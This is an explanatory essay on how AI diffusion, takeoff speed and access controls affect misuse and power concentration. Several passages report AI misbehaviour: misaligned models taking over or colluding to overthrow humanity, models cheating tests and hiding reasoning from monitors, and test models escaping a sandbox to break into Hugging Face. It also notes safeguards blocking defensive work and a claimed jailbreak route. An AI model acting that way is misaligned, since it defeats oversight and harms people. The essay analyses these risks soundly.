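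| What partial adoption achieves | Protects those who install the fix and leaves others exposed | Slows the disease for everyone but may not stop it |

An organisation that installs a software patch gets much of the benefit itself, so it has a reason to act even if others don't. Landlords get little of the benefit of cleaner air, so they will probably install too few air filters unless governments subsidise or require them. Unlike many security measures, filters are also useful in years when no attack happens because they prevent colds and flu, which gives employers and schools a reason to buy them now.

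The people who maintain software often gain less from it than the people who use it. Thousands of companies, for example, rely on free programs that a few volunteers maintain. AI developers, by contrast, can profit from defensive work. Anthropic, for example, sells tools that protect customers against the kind of model it builds. These sales could fund a lot of defence, but mainly for customers who can afford it.

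Who runs the defences also affects the concentration of power. Buterin would rather make everyone harder to hurt than watch everyone to catch attackers, partly because an AI system or a government could take over a central surveillance system. Air filters, for example, protect people without recording anything. Infection sensors could protect people just as well if they alerted only the wearer, but a government that received every result would also learn a lot about where people had been.

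### Threats that resilience handles badly

Society usually adapts by noticing harm, trying a response and adjusting the response. This works for phishing, where a company can learn from each attempt, but much less well when the first successful attack does permanent damage. Bernardi and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress could create new problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the harm might be irreversible.

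Toner is also pessimistic about defenders' ability to handle several new threats at once. If new cyberattacks, a pandemic and severe economic disruption all came within a few years, each crisis would take money and expert attention away from the others. For example, the engineers who could restart a damaged power grid might be ill.

Other threats get around the available defences altogether. Buterin's pandemic measures don't protect against insect-sized killer drones or mirror life. Mirror life consists of organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. He thinks people could develop defences against both threats, but would have to do so separately.

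Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from her argument for adaptation buffers. People have long experience with technologies that give criminals more power, but none with machines smarter and more capable than people. The buffer would also help little against takeover. It lets defenders prepare for misuse while a dangerous capability is still confined to a few companies, but a misaligned frontier model could be dangerous inside the company that built it, before anyone else had a copy. In that case *L* is zero, and defenders have only the warning time. The same is true if a company head or president uses exclusive access to the best AI to seize power.

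Bernardi and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about dealing with a slower loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make better ones. They suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, auditing AI systems, and removing harmful ones from important roles. These measures depend on people acting while they still have the knowledge and authority to overrule the AI.

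## How the start, speed and height of takeoff change the answer

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders argued that wide access to AI would make people safer. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023) recounts that Musk told the journalist Steven Levy the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Sam Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, much as the good majority of people contain the bad few. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than the others, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or the wrong person controlled it.

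In *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander (2015) argued that sharing AI openly would be useless in a "hard takeoff", in which AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human level in a month. People would lose control soon after the first useful AI appeared, so it wouldn't matter how many of them had a copy. Openness would also help the least careful developer. A careful team might publish its designs and spend years testing them, while someone else downloaded them and ran them at once. Alexander agreed that sharing makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, since many developers would then have about equally good systems.

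Alexander thought the danger that openness guards against was small even in a slow takeoff. He argued that a government would act against any company that became a quarter as powerful as itself, unless the company's AI improved too quickly for officials to respond. Such action offers some protection against an ambitious company, but none against a president or general who uses AI to seize power from inside the government.

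*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* argues that a fast takeoff is unlikely because an AI has to interact with the world to gain knowledge. It adds that early human-level systems would use so many resources that governments could find and stop secret ones. OpenAI's founders conceded more to Alexander's argument. According to Internal Tech Emails, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. In January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits rather than the science. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024).

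Alexander has also changed his mind, and *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a neutral position on open-weight models. He explains that his earlier objection assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them compete at the frontier. Training turned out to take enormous computing power, so most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one. This makes open release less dangerous than he had feared, but also less useful for keeping up with a leader whose AI is improving quickly.

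### What a four-month lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If a follower reaches every level of capability four months after the leader, which is close to the current lag of open-weight models, it is four months of progress behind at the recent pace. If AI improves ten times as fast, the same four-month lag equals 3.3 years of progress at the recent pace, more than the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

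The gap grows that large only if the takeoff lasts at least four months. If the takeoff instead covers just two years of progress before normal speed resumes, the leader finishes it in 2.4 months and is then about 2.1 years ahead, because the follower hasn't started its own takeoff. The follower starts at four months and finishes at about 6.4 months, when the gap is back to four months.

In general, let *s* be the speed of the takeoff as a multiple of normal speed, *H* its height in years of normal progress, and *L* the lag in years. The largest gap is the smaller of

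*s* × *L*  and  *L* + *H* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The gap takes *L* + *H*/*s* years from the start of the leader's takeoff to return to its original size. The last column of the table shows what happens if the follower improves at normal speed throughout.

| Speed | Height | Largest gap | Time until the gap is back to normal | Lasting gap if the follower never speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times normal | 2 years | 1.0 years | 12 months | 1.7 years |
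| 3 times normal | 20 years | 1.0 years | 7 years | 13.7 years |
| 10 times normal | 2 years | 2.1 years | 6.4 months | 2.1 years |
| 10 times normal | 20 years | 3.3 years | 28 months | 18.3 years |
| 100 times normal | 20 years | 20.1 years | 6.4 months | 20.1 years |

If the follower can accelerate too, a slow takeoff keeps the gap modest even if AI eventually becomes extremely capable. A low takeoff also limits the gap, however fast it is. The danger comes from a takeoff that is both fast and high, because the leader can be decades ahead before the follower begins.

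A brief lead could still do lasting damage. In the takeoff with ten times normal speed and a height of two years, the leader is more than a year ahead for about four and a half months. That's long enough to break into many rivals' systems, though probably too short to build an army of robots. The leader could also use the time to make its lead last, for example by buying most of the available chips.

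### When the follower cannot accelerate

A takeoff would probably depend on unreleased models doing AI research on a very large number of chips. A follower with a slightly older open-weight model and a small data centre might speed up its research only a little. Even a follower with the leader's model could fall behind if it couldn't afford to run the model for long, since some newer models seem to keep producing better results as they use more computation.

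In the model, a follower that stays at normal speed never recovers the lost ground unless the leader slows below normal speed. After the takeoff with a height of two years, the follower reaches the leader's new level about 26 months after the leader does, instead of four months. After one with a height of 20 years, the lag is roughly 18 to 20 years if the takeoff was at least ten times normal speed. These longer lags give society more time to prepare for misuse of the follower's models, but they leave the leader with capabilities that nobody else has.

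Takeoff also puts more threats into each adaptation buffer. If AI gains three dangerous new abilities in a year of normal progress, a four-month gap contains one ability that the leader has and the public doesn't. At ten times normal speed, the same gap contains ten. If the follower accelerates too, defenders still have only four months to deal with all of them. If the follower can't accelerate, defenders have longer for each threat but still face many at once, and a thief who stole the leader's weights would get all of those abilities at once.

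Warning times also get shorter. If progress were ten times faster, a danger that forecasters would normally see six months ahead would arrive in about 18 days. AI could help programmers write patches faster, so some software defences might keep up, but vaccine trials and building work would speed up much less. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should start preparing now for the wide range of changes a takeoff would bring, not only for the risk of misaligned AI.

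Alexander's case for leaving open-weight models alone also depends on how fast AI improves. He expects governments to do little until a small disaster prompts them to do a great deal. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so an attack that kills a few people would probably lead to a ban in time. But he admits that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so a small attack might not come first.

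Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. Suppose each doubling takes a year at normal speed, and terrorists attempt an attack every two years on average. The chance of at least one attempt during those nine years is about 99%. At ten times normal speed, the nine doublings take about 11 months, and the chance of an attempt falls to about 36%. That chance would be higher if AI also made attempts more common, as Alexander expects.

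### How fast and how high a takeoff might be

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of a software-driven takeoff in a 2025 paper for Forethought, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They put the chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years at about 20%. If three years of progress happened in one, a developer four months behind the leader would trail by about a year of progress at the earlier pace. If ten years did, the gap would be 3.3 years. The estimates depend on quantities that nobody can measure well, such as how quickly good research ideas run out.

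A takeoff's effect on the concentration of power depends on its cause as well as its size. Davidson and colleagues expect a takeoff driven only by software to concentrate power in one country or company, because it could happen inside a few data centres. If progress also required better chips and more chip factories, many countries and industries would have to take part, and each would have some bargaining power.

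So far, AI has sped up parts of AI research much more than the whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labour. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent use, partly because computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run.

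By October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's November update. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers giving agents different tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

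The main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from people, though one researcher credited an agent with important suggestions, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but at face value they imply only about 17% faster progress.

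Some OpenAI researchers said agents still lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work that people had to check closely before scaling it up, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

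These results don't rule out a sudden acceleration later, because the parts of research that AI can't do limit its overall speed. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast, and 99% to make it a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration could therefore come as AI takes over the last few tasks, including choosing which ideas to pursue. One OpenAI researcher still felt better than AI at choosing ideas, but had no confidence that the advantage would last.

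### Could the second-best AI protect people?

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and quickly builds superintelligence. In one ending, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin objected that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install air filters and sensors in people's homes.

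Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic only if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, though he doesn't support speeding up the frontier merely because a developer shares its work. He also thinks imperfect defences could be useful, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

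Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier on this view. But he doubted that an independent second-best AI would exist, because he expected the leading American companies to merge or the leader to drive its rivals out of business. Even if rivals survived, he thought a six-month lead would probably be too large. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need trustworthy AI, and he expected that making AI safe would take more than three months of extra work.

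Davidson replied that six months seemed tolerable because large physical projects take years. He thought one company with well-aligned AI could help protect everyone even if it wasn't in the lead, which is a reason not to merge the Western projects. His point about timing is strongest for a takeover that needs factories and robots, and weaker for a pathogen, which an attacker could release long before most buildings had filters.

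In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden raised the separate problem that if all the most advanced AIs were misaligned, they could work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Having several companies wouldn't prevent this, and Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would probably train their systems with similar methods and data.

Davidson suggested that people could offer one of the AIs a deal to expose the others. Humans can communicate with AIs too, and courts and contracts make human promises more credible than those of an AI planning to break the law. Finnveden favoured trying this but didn't think it would work reliably. He doubted that people would offer a large enough share of future resources, or that they could still tell which AI was telling the truth once all the AIs were far smarter than any human.

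Spreading AI among several developers therefore protects against a takeover by one person or one AI only if the developers stay reasonably close in capability and at least one has systems that people can trust. A fast takeoff makes both conditions less likely. At ten times normal speed, Kokotajlo's three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the normal rate, and his six-month lead equals five years.

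### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone, simply because its economy grew faster than everyone else's. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which Davidson wrote, examines how this could happen after AI and robots had replaced most human labour. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger, for example according to

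*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose two blocs that don't trade begin with 60% and 40% of world output. By the time the larger bloc's output has grown tenfold, the smaller's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger has 86% of the total. When the larger's output has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the split would have stayed at 60 and 40.

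Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. To outgrow the rest, a country would need more than half of world output, or the others could form a larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable change would bring the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

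No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut a country's output to a third. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept this if its economy would soon be doubling at least once a year. It could also use the threat of ending trade to negotiate terms that kept its advantage.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a stronger objection. Followers can copy products that the leader had to invent, and the leader's own companies would want to sell to them. For example, German factories have workers and machines that American AI companies would find very useful, and much of the new production would therefore take place in Germany. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block profitable sales and keep new methods secret. He thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, which might come from an alliance trying to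 outgrow authoritarian countries or from a small group that had seized power.

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo objected that copying wouldn't keep up with a takeoff. If one country progressed a hundred times as fast as normal, foreign engineers without comparable AI would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also get harder once AI had replaced the people who knew the secrets.

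Davidson expected copying to speed up too if the follower had good AI, since copying a finished product should be easier than inventing one. He conceded that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But once software progress levelled off, Germany would have access to roughly equal AI, and it might then catch up if factories and robots still had years of growth ahead.

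Kokotajlo expected the two kinds of growth to overlap, so the leader might already control more than half of the productive economy by the time others had equally good AI. They therefore disagree mainly about when software progress will level off and how soon robots could build more robots. Wide access to AI would protect other countries far better if physical growth stayed slow for several years.

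One company could outgrow the world too, but Davidson considers this unlikely. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. If it bought $1 trillion of machines and factories and had nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson had estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AI reached human level, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion. He later judged faster growth more plausible, because a software takeoff might first give the company much better AI.

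A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources, which it could still hold after others had copied its technology. Those resources include far more energy than is available on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. A November 2026 Forethought podcast discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. Dominance in space might also undermine nuclear deterrence. Avi Parrack, a guest on the podcast, expects the United States to build the capability to undermine deterrence but refrain from using it.

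### Is it better for takeoff to start early?

In his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman preferred a takeoff that started soon and moved slowly. He reasoned that an early start would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that developers could immediately use for much better AI. If the number of AI chips tripled every year, a breakthrough five years later could run on 243 times as many. A slow takeoff would give people time to learn from each new system before the next one appeared.

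But starting early doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, because companies that respond to early success by buying far more chips create the conditions for a faster one. Alexander was wary of OpenAI's reassurances for another reason. *[Linkpost] Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* recounts that he compared the company to an ExxonMobil that promised to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat.

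Extra years would help most with the slowest defences, such as fitting air filters in a country's buildings. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He would slow it with a treaty restricting the most advanced hardware. Unlike restricting software alone, this would also limit the overhang that worried Altman.

A later start also has costs. Davidson notes that robotics would have more time to improve, so physical growth could follow a software takeoff much more quickly. If governments and companies did nothing with the extra years, society might face the same threats with more chips and better robots. More years seem worth having if defenders use them and the supply of chips doesn't grow unchecked. The case for an early start is strongest if neither condition is likely to be met.

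### Does diffusion itself speed up takeoff?

Spreading AI could make takeoff start sooner or go faster, which would undo some of the benefits of spreading it. In his work on openness in AI development, Bostrom noted that publishing code and methods lets more people use them and saves researchers from repeating one another's work, but can also reduce the profit a company expects from an invention, and so its reason to invest. He expected openness to speed up the use of existing methods slightly in the short run, since so much was already public.

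Bostrom also expected openness to narrow the gap between competing developers. This can reduce the danger of concentrated power, because it is harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits. But it can also increase the danger of an accident, because it is harder for the leader to stop and test its systems when a short pause could lose it the lead.

OpenAI's history illustrates the problem. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a credible new rival made Google's DeepMind more dangerous by starting a race, and that OpenAI's published results could help less careful developers join in. A commenter on Akash's linkpost argued in 2023 that the release of ChatGPT gave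 investors and governments a vivid reason to spend more on AI.

How a product spreads also affects how much money goes into the next one. A company that sells access can spend the revenue on chips and research. If someone else gives away a model that is nearly as good, customers pay less and the leader has less to spend, though it may also feel more pressure to hurry. Goods such as air filters and vaccines raise this problem much less, because rivals learn almost nothing about how to build better AI when a company sells or shares them.

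### Slowing takeoff down

Some AI developers now want to limit the speed of takeoff directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legally requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

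Such a wait would slow progress most in a fast takeoff. Suppose a company needs two months to build each new generation of AI, and each is worth 20 months of normal progress, so that AI improves ten times as fast as normal. A 60-day wait would cut this to about five times, and a 90-day wait to about four. With the 90-day wait, a follower four months behind the leader in a long takeoff would trail by at most 1.3 years of normal progress, instead of 3.3. If each generation took a year to build, the same waits would slow progress by only 14% to 20%.

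If the leader alone waited, one 90-day wait would use up three months of a four-month lead. This would reduce the concentration of power, but it might put a less careful developer in front. Companies therefore have good reason to insist that the rule cover their competitors, but an American law couldn't make a Chinese company wait.

Companies might also keep their researchers and chips busy with older models during the wait. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, OpenAI's computing power for a set of training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but its researchers used about 85% of the freed computing power on other models. A wait that covered only the newest model would therefore slow takeoff by less than the calculation suggests, unless the older models had little left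 to contribute.

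## Who is given access first, and who decides

A company that holds back a powerful model has to decide who may use it in the meantime. Under selective access, as in Project Glasswing, defenders such as browser makers and banks get a head start, and the public gets access later.

Whoever decides who gets access first gains power over everyone who wants it. A bank that can search its systems for flaws with the best AI is safer than a competitor that can't, so both have a reason to stay on good terms with the company or official who decides. *AI-Enabled Coups* also proposes a form of selective access, in which several independent parties would share frontier AI, but the recipients would be people who can check the developer. A company that selects recipients to protect software has no particular reason to include its own critics.

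### Rationing by request and by person

A developer can restrict which requests its model answers, which people may use it, or both. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable has cautious safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos is for a small group of partners and lacks some of those safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this division when it released version 5.2 of both in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

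The line between the two has moved quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of that kind, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Customers then complained that it refused them too often. By September Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page mentions an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. Customers can see that the model refuses less, but they can't easily tell whether Anthropic has built a more accurate filter or accepted more risk to keep their business.

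OpenAI relies more on checking who the user is. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026. In its example, a user who wants to check that a fix works asks for a working attack on a published flaw. For ordinary users, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help. For a security worker whom OpenAI has vetted, GPT-5.5 writes the attack but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, will also run it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

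Every approved account is another target for attackers. If an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance per year of taking over any given account, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 5% with 50 approved organisations, 18% with 200, and over 99% with 5,000. To reduce this risk, OpenAI requires users of its most permissive models to log in by methods that resist phishing. A stolen account does less damage than stolen weights, because the company can notice the misuse and close the account. But developers still have a reason to keep their lists short, and a short list is likely to leave out small hospitals and volunteer programmers.

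### Models that stay inside the company

The most restrictive choice is to let only employees use a model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though smaller than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The same month, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its possible hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

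On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether anyone could safely release the companies' strongest models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to keep training new ones at all. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They worried that training by trial and reward teaches models to cheat on their tests and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

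One compromise under discussion was to offer the models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. A mathematician could then use a model to look for proofs but could not ask it to break into a bank.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't by itself make it safe, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even if doing so hurt the company. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first. Two dozen anonymous sources are good evidence of a serious debate, but they can't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees took each side.

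Anthropic's reply is correct for both misuse and accidents. If a company keeps a model to itself, criminals can't use it unless they steal it, but the company's executives still can, and so can any government that controls the company. Outsiders would also find it harder to learn what the model can do. An internal model can still harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

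### Why Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it didn't know who had attacked it. The attacker had hidden malicious code in a dataset, and the code ran when Hugging Face's systems processed the file. The attacker then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion.

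Hugging Face had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. It wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline and list the stolen credentials, which required sending real attack commands and malicious code to a model. The company first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

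Running the model itself also let Hugging Face avoid sending another company the credentials that the log referred to. Vetting wouldn't have solved that problem, but it might have prevented the refusals, because OpenAI's programme already covered the analysis of malicious software. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the attack. A programme like this helps defenders who join before an emergency, but few organisations know in advance that they will need it, and if they apply during an attack, approval may come too late.

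Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* points out that the company hosts open models, so it has a business interest in this advice. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The case is strong evidence that strict filters can block urgent defensive work, but weaker evidence of how often that happens.

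### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Governments can also decide who gets access, and can overrule a company that has already released a model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

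Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable in thousands of hours of testing, and that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop almost every new release in the industry.

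This is only Anthropic's account. The government might have known something it didn't want to put in a letter, but without published reasons, outsiders couldn't judge whether the order was sensible. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that makes the process transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

The government had lifted the controls by July 9, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). A short suspension can still change what customers do later. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the industry was frozen while it waited for a more coherent policy. Saif Khan expected much of the world to shift somewhat towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't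 switch off. Investors and executives told Axios, in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), that they wanted rules rather than improvised decisions.

### Export controls on chips and weights

The United States has tried to write general rules for access abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule, which let close allies buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, limited sales to most other countries, and kept the chips from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 calculations.

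The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reports that officials judged that the economic and social benefits of such models outweighed the threat. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open AI development outside the controls. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The exemption did avoid one unenforceable rule. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at certain chokepoints once a developer has published the weights.

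The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. According to AI Central, the administration partly relaxed its chip restrictions that December, and in January 2026 it began to review exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Members of Congress have proposed tighter controls. The Chip Security Act would require tracking technology in exported chips. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to AI services that foreigners use over the internet, according to The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*. The article warns that shutting out ordinary foreign customers would send them to America's competitors. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to chips.

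China has moved in the other direction on weights. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models, and one option was to forbid public release, according to The Wire China (2026). China published draft export controls on October 16. The thresholds include 10^26 calculations in training, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the parameter threshold.

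Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, which suppliers can withdraw. The draft would restrict access that suppliers can't take back. If the draft became law, a foreign company that now runs a Chinese model on its own computers might have to rent the next version from a supplier that Beijing could order to cut off its access.

The final rules may be milder than the draft. The public consultation closed on November 15, and Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off open models but is making clear that it can. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, which will help officials decide what to license. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the draft hadn't stopped major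 releases by then.

### Countries that build on other countries' models

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the Chinese draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Such a shift would matter to many governments. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Some projects build models, and most of those that disclose a base model adapted a foreign open-weight one. About three-fifths of these foreign base models are American, with Meta's Llama the most common. Chinese models have a role in projects in six countries: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

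A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but it still depends on a foreign company to release the next one. Countries that chose American models face this uncertainty too, since Meta has not released the weights of its later model, Muse Spark.

More governments are training models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign ones. Such efforts now make up about 40% of the model projects that CNAS tracks, but all of their models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. A weak model can be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. But a weak model would be much less useful for defending against an attacker with a frontier model.

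CNAS concludes that even close allies won't accept full dependence on American AI, and that the United States should make access to its technology more predictable, transparent and reliable. An order like the one in June makes this harder, even if it lasts only a few weeks.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

American companies also depend on Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 congressional report on this dependence. In August, open-weight models handled 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, and most of those models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks but agrees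 with its recommendation that the United States develop better open-weight models.

By July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, create competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. The letter admits that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

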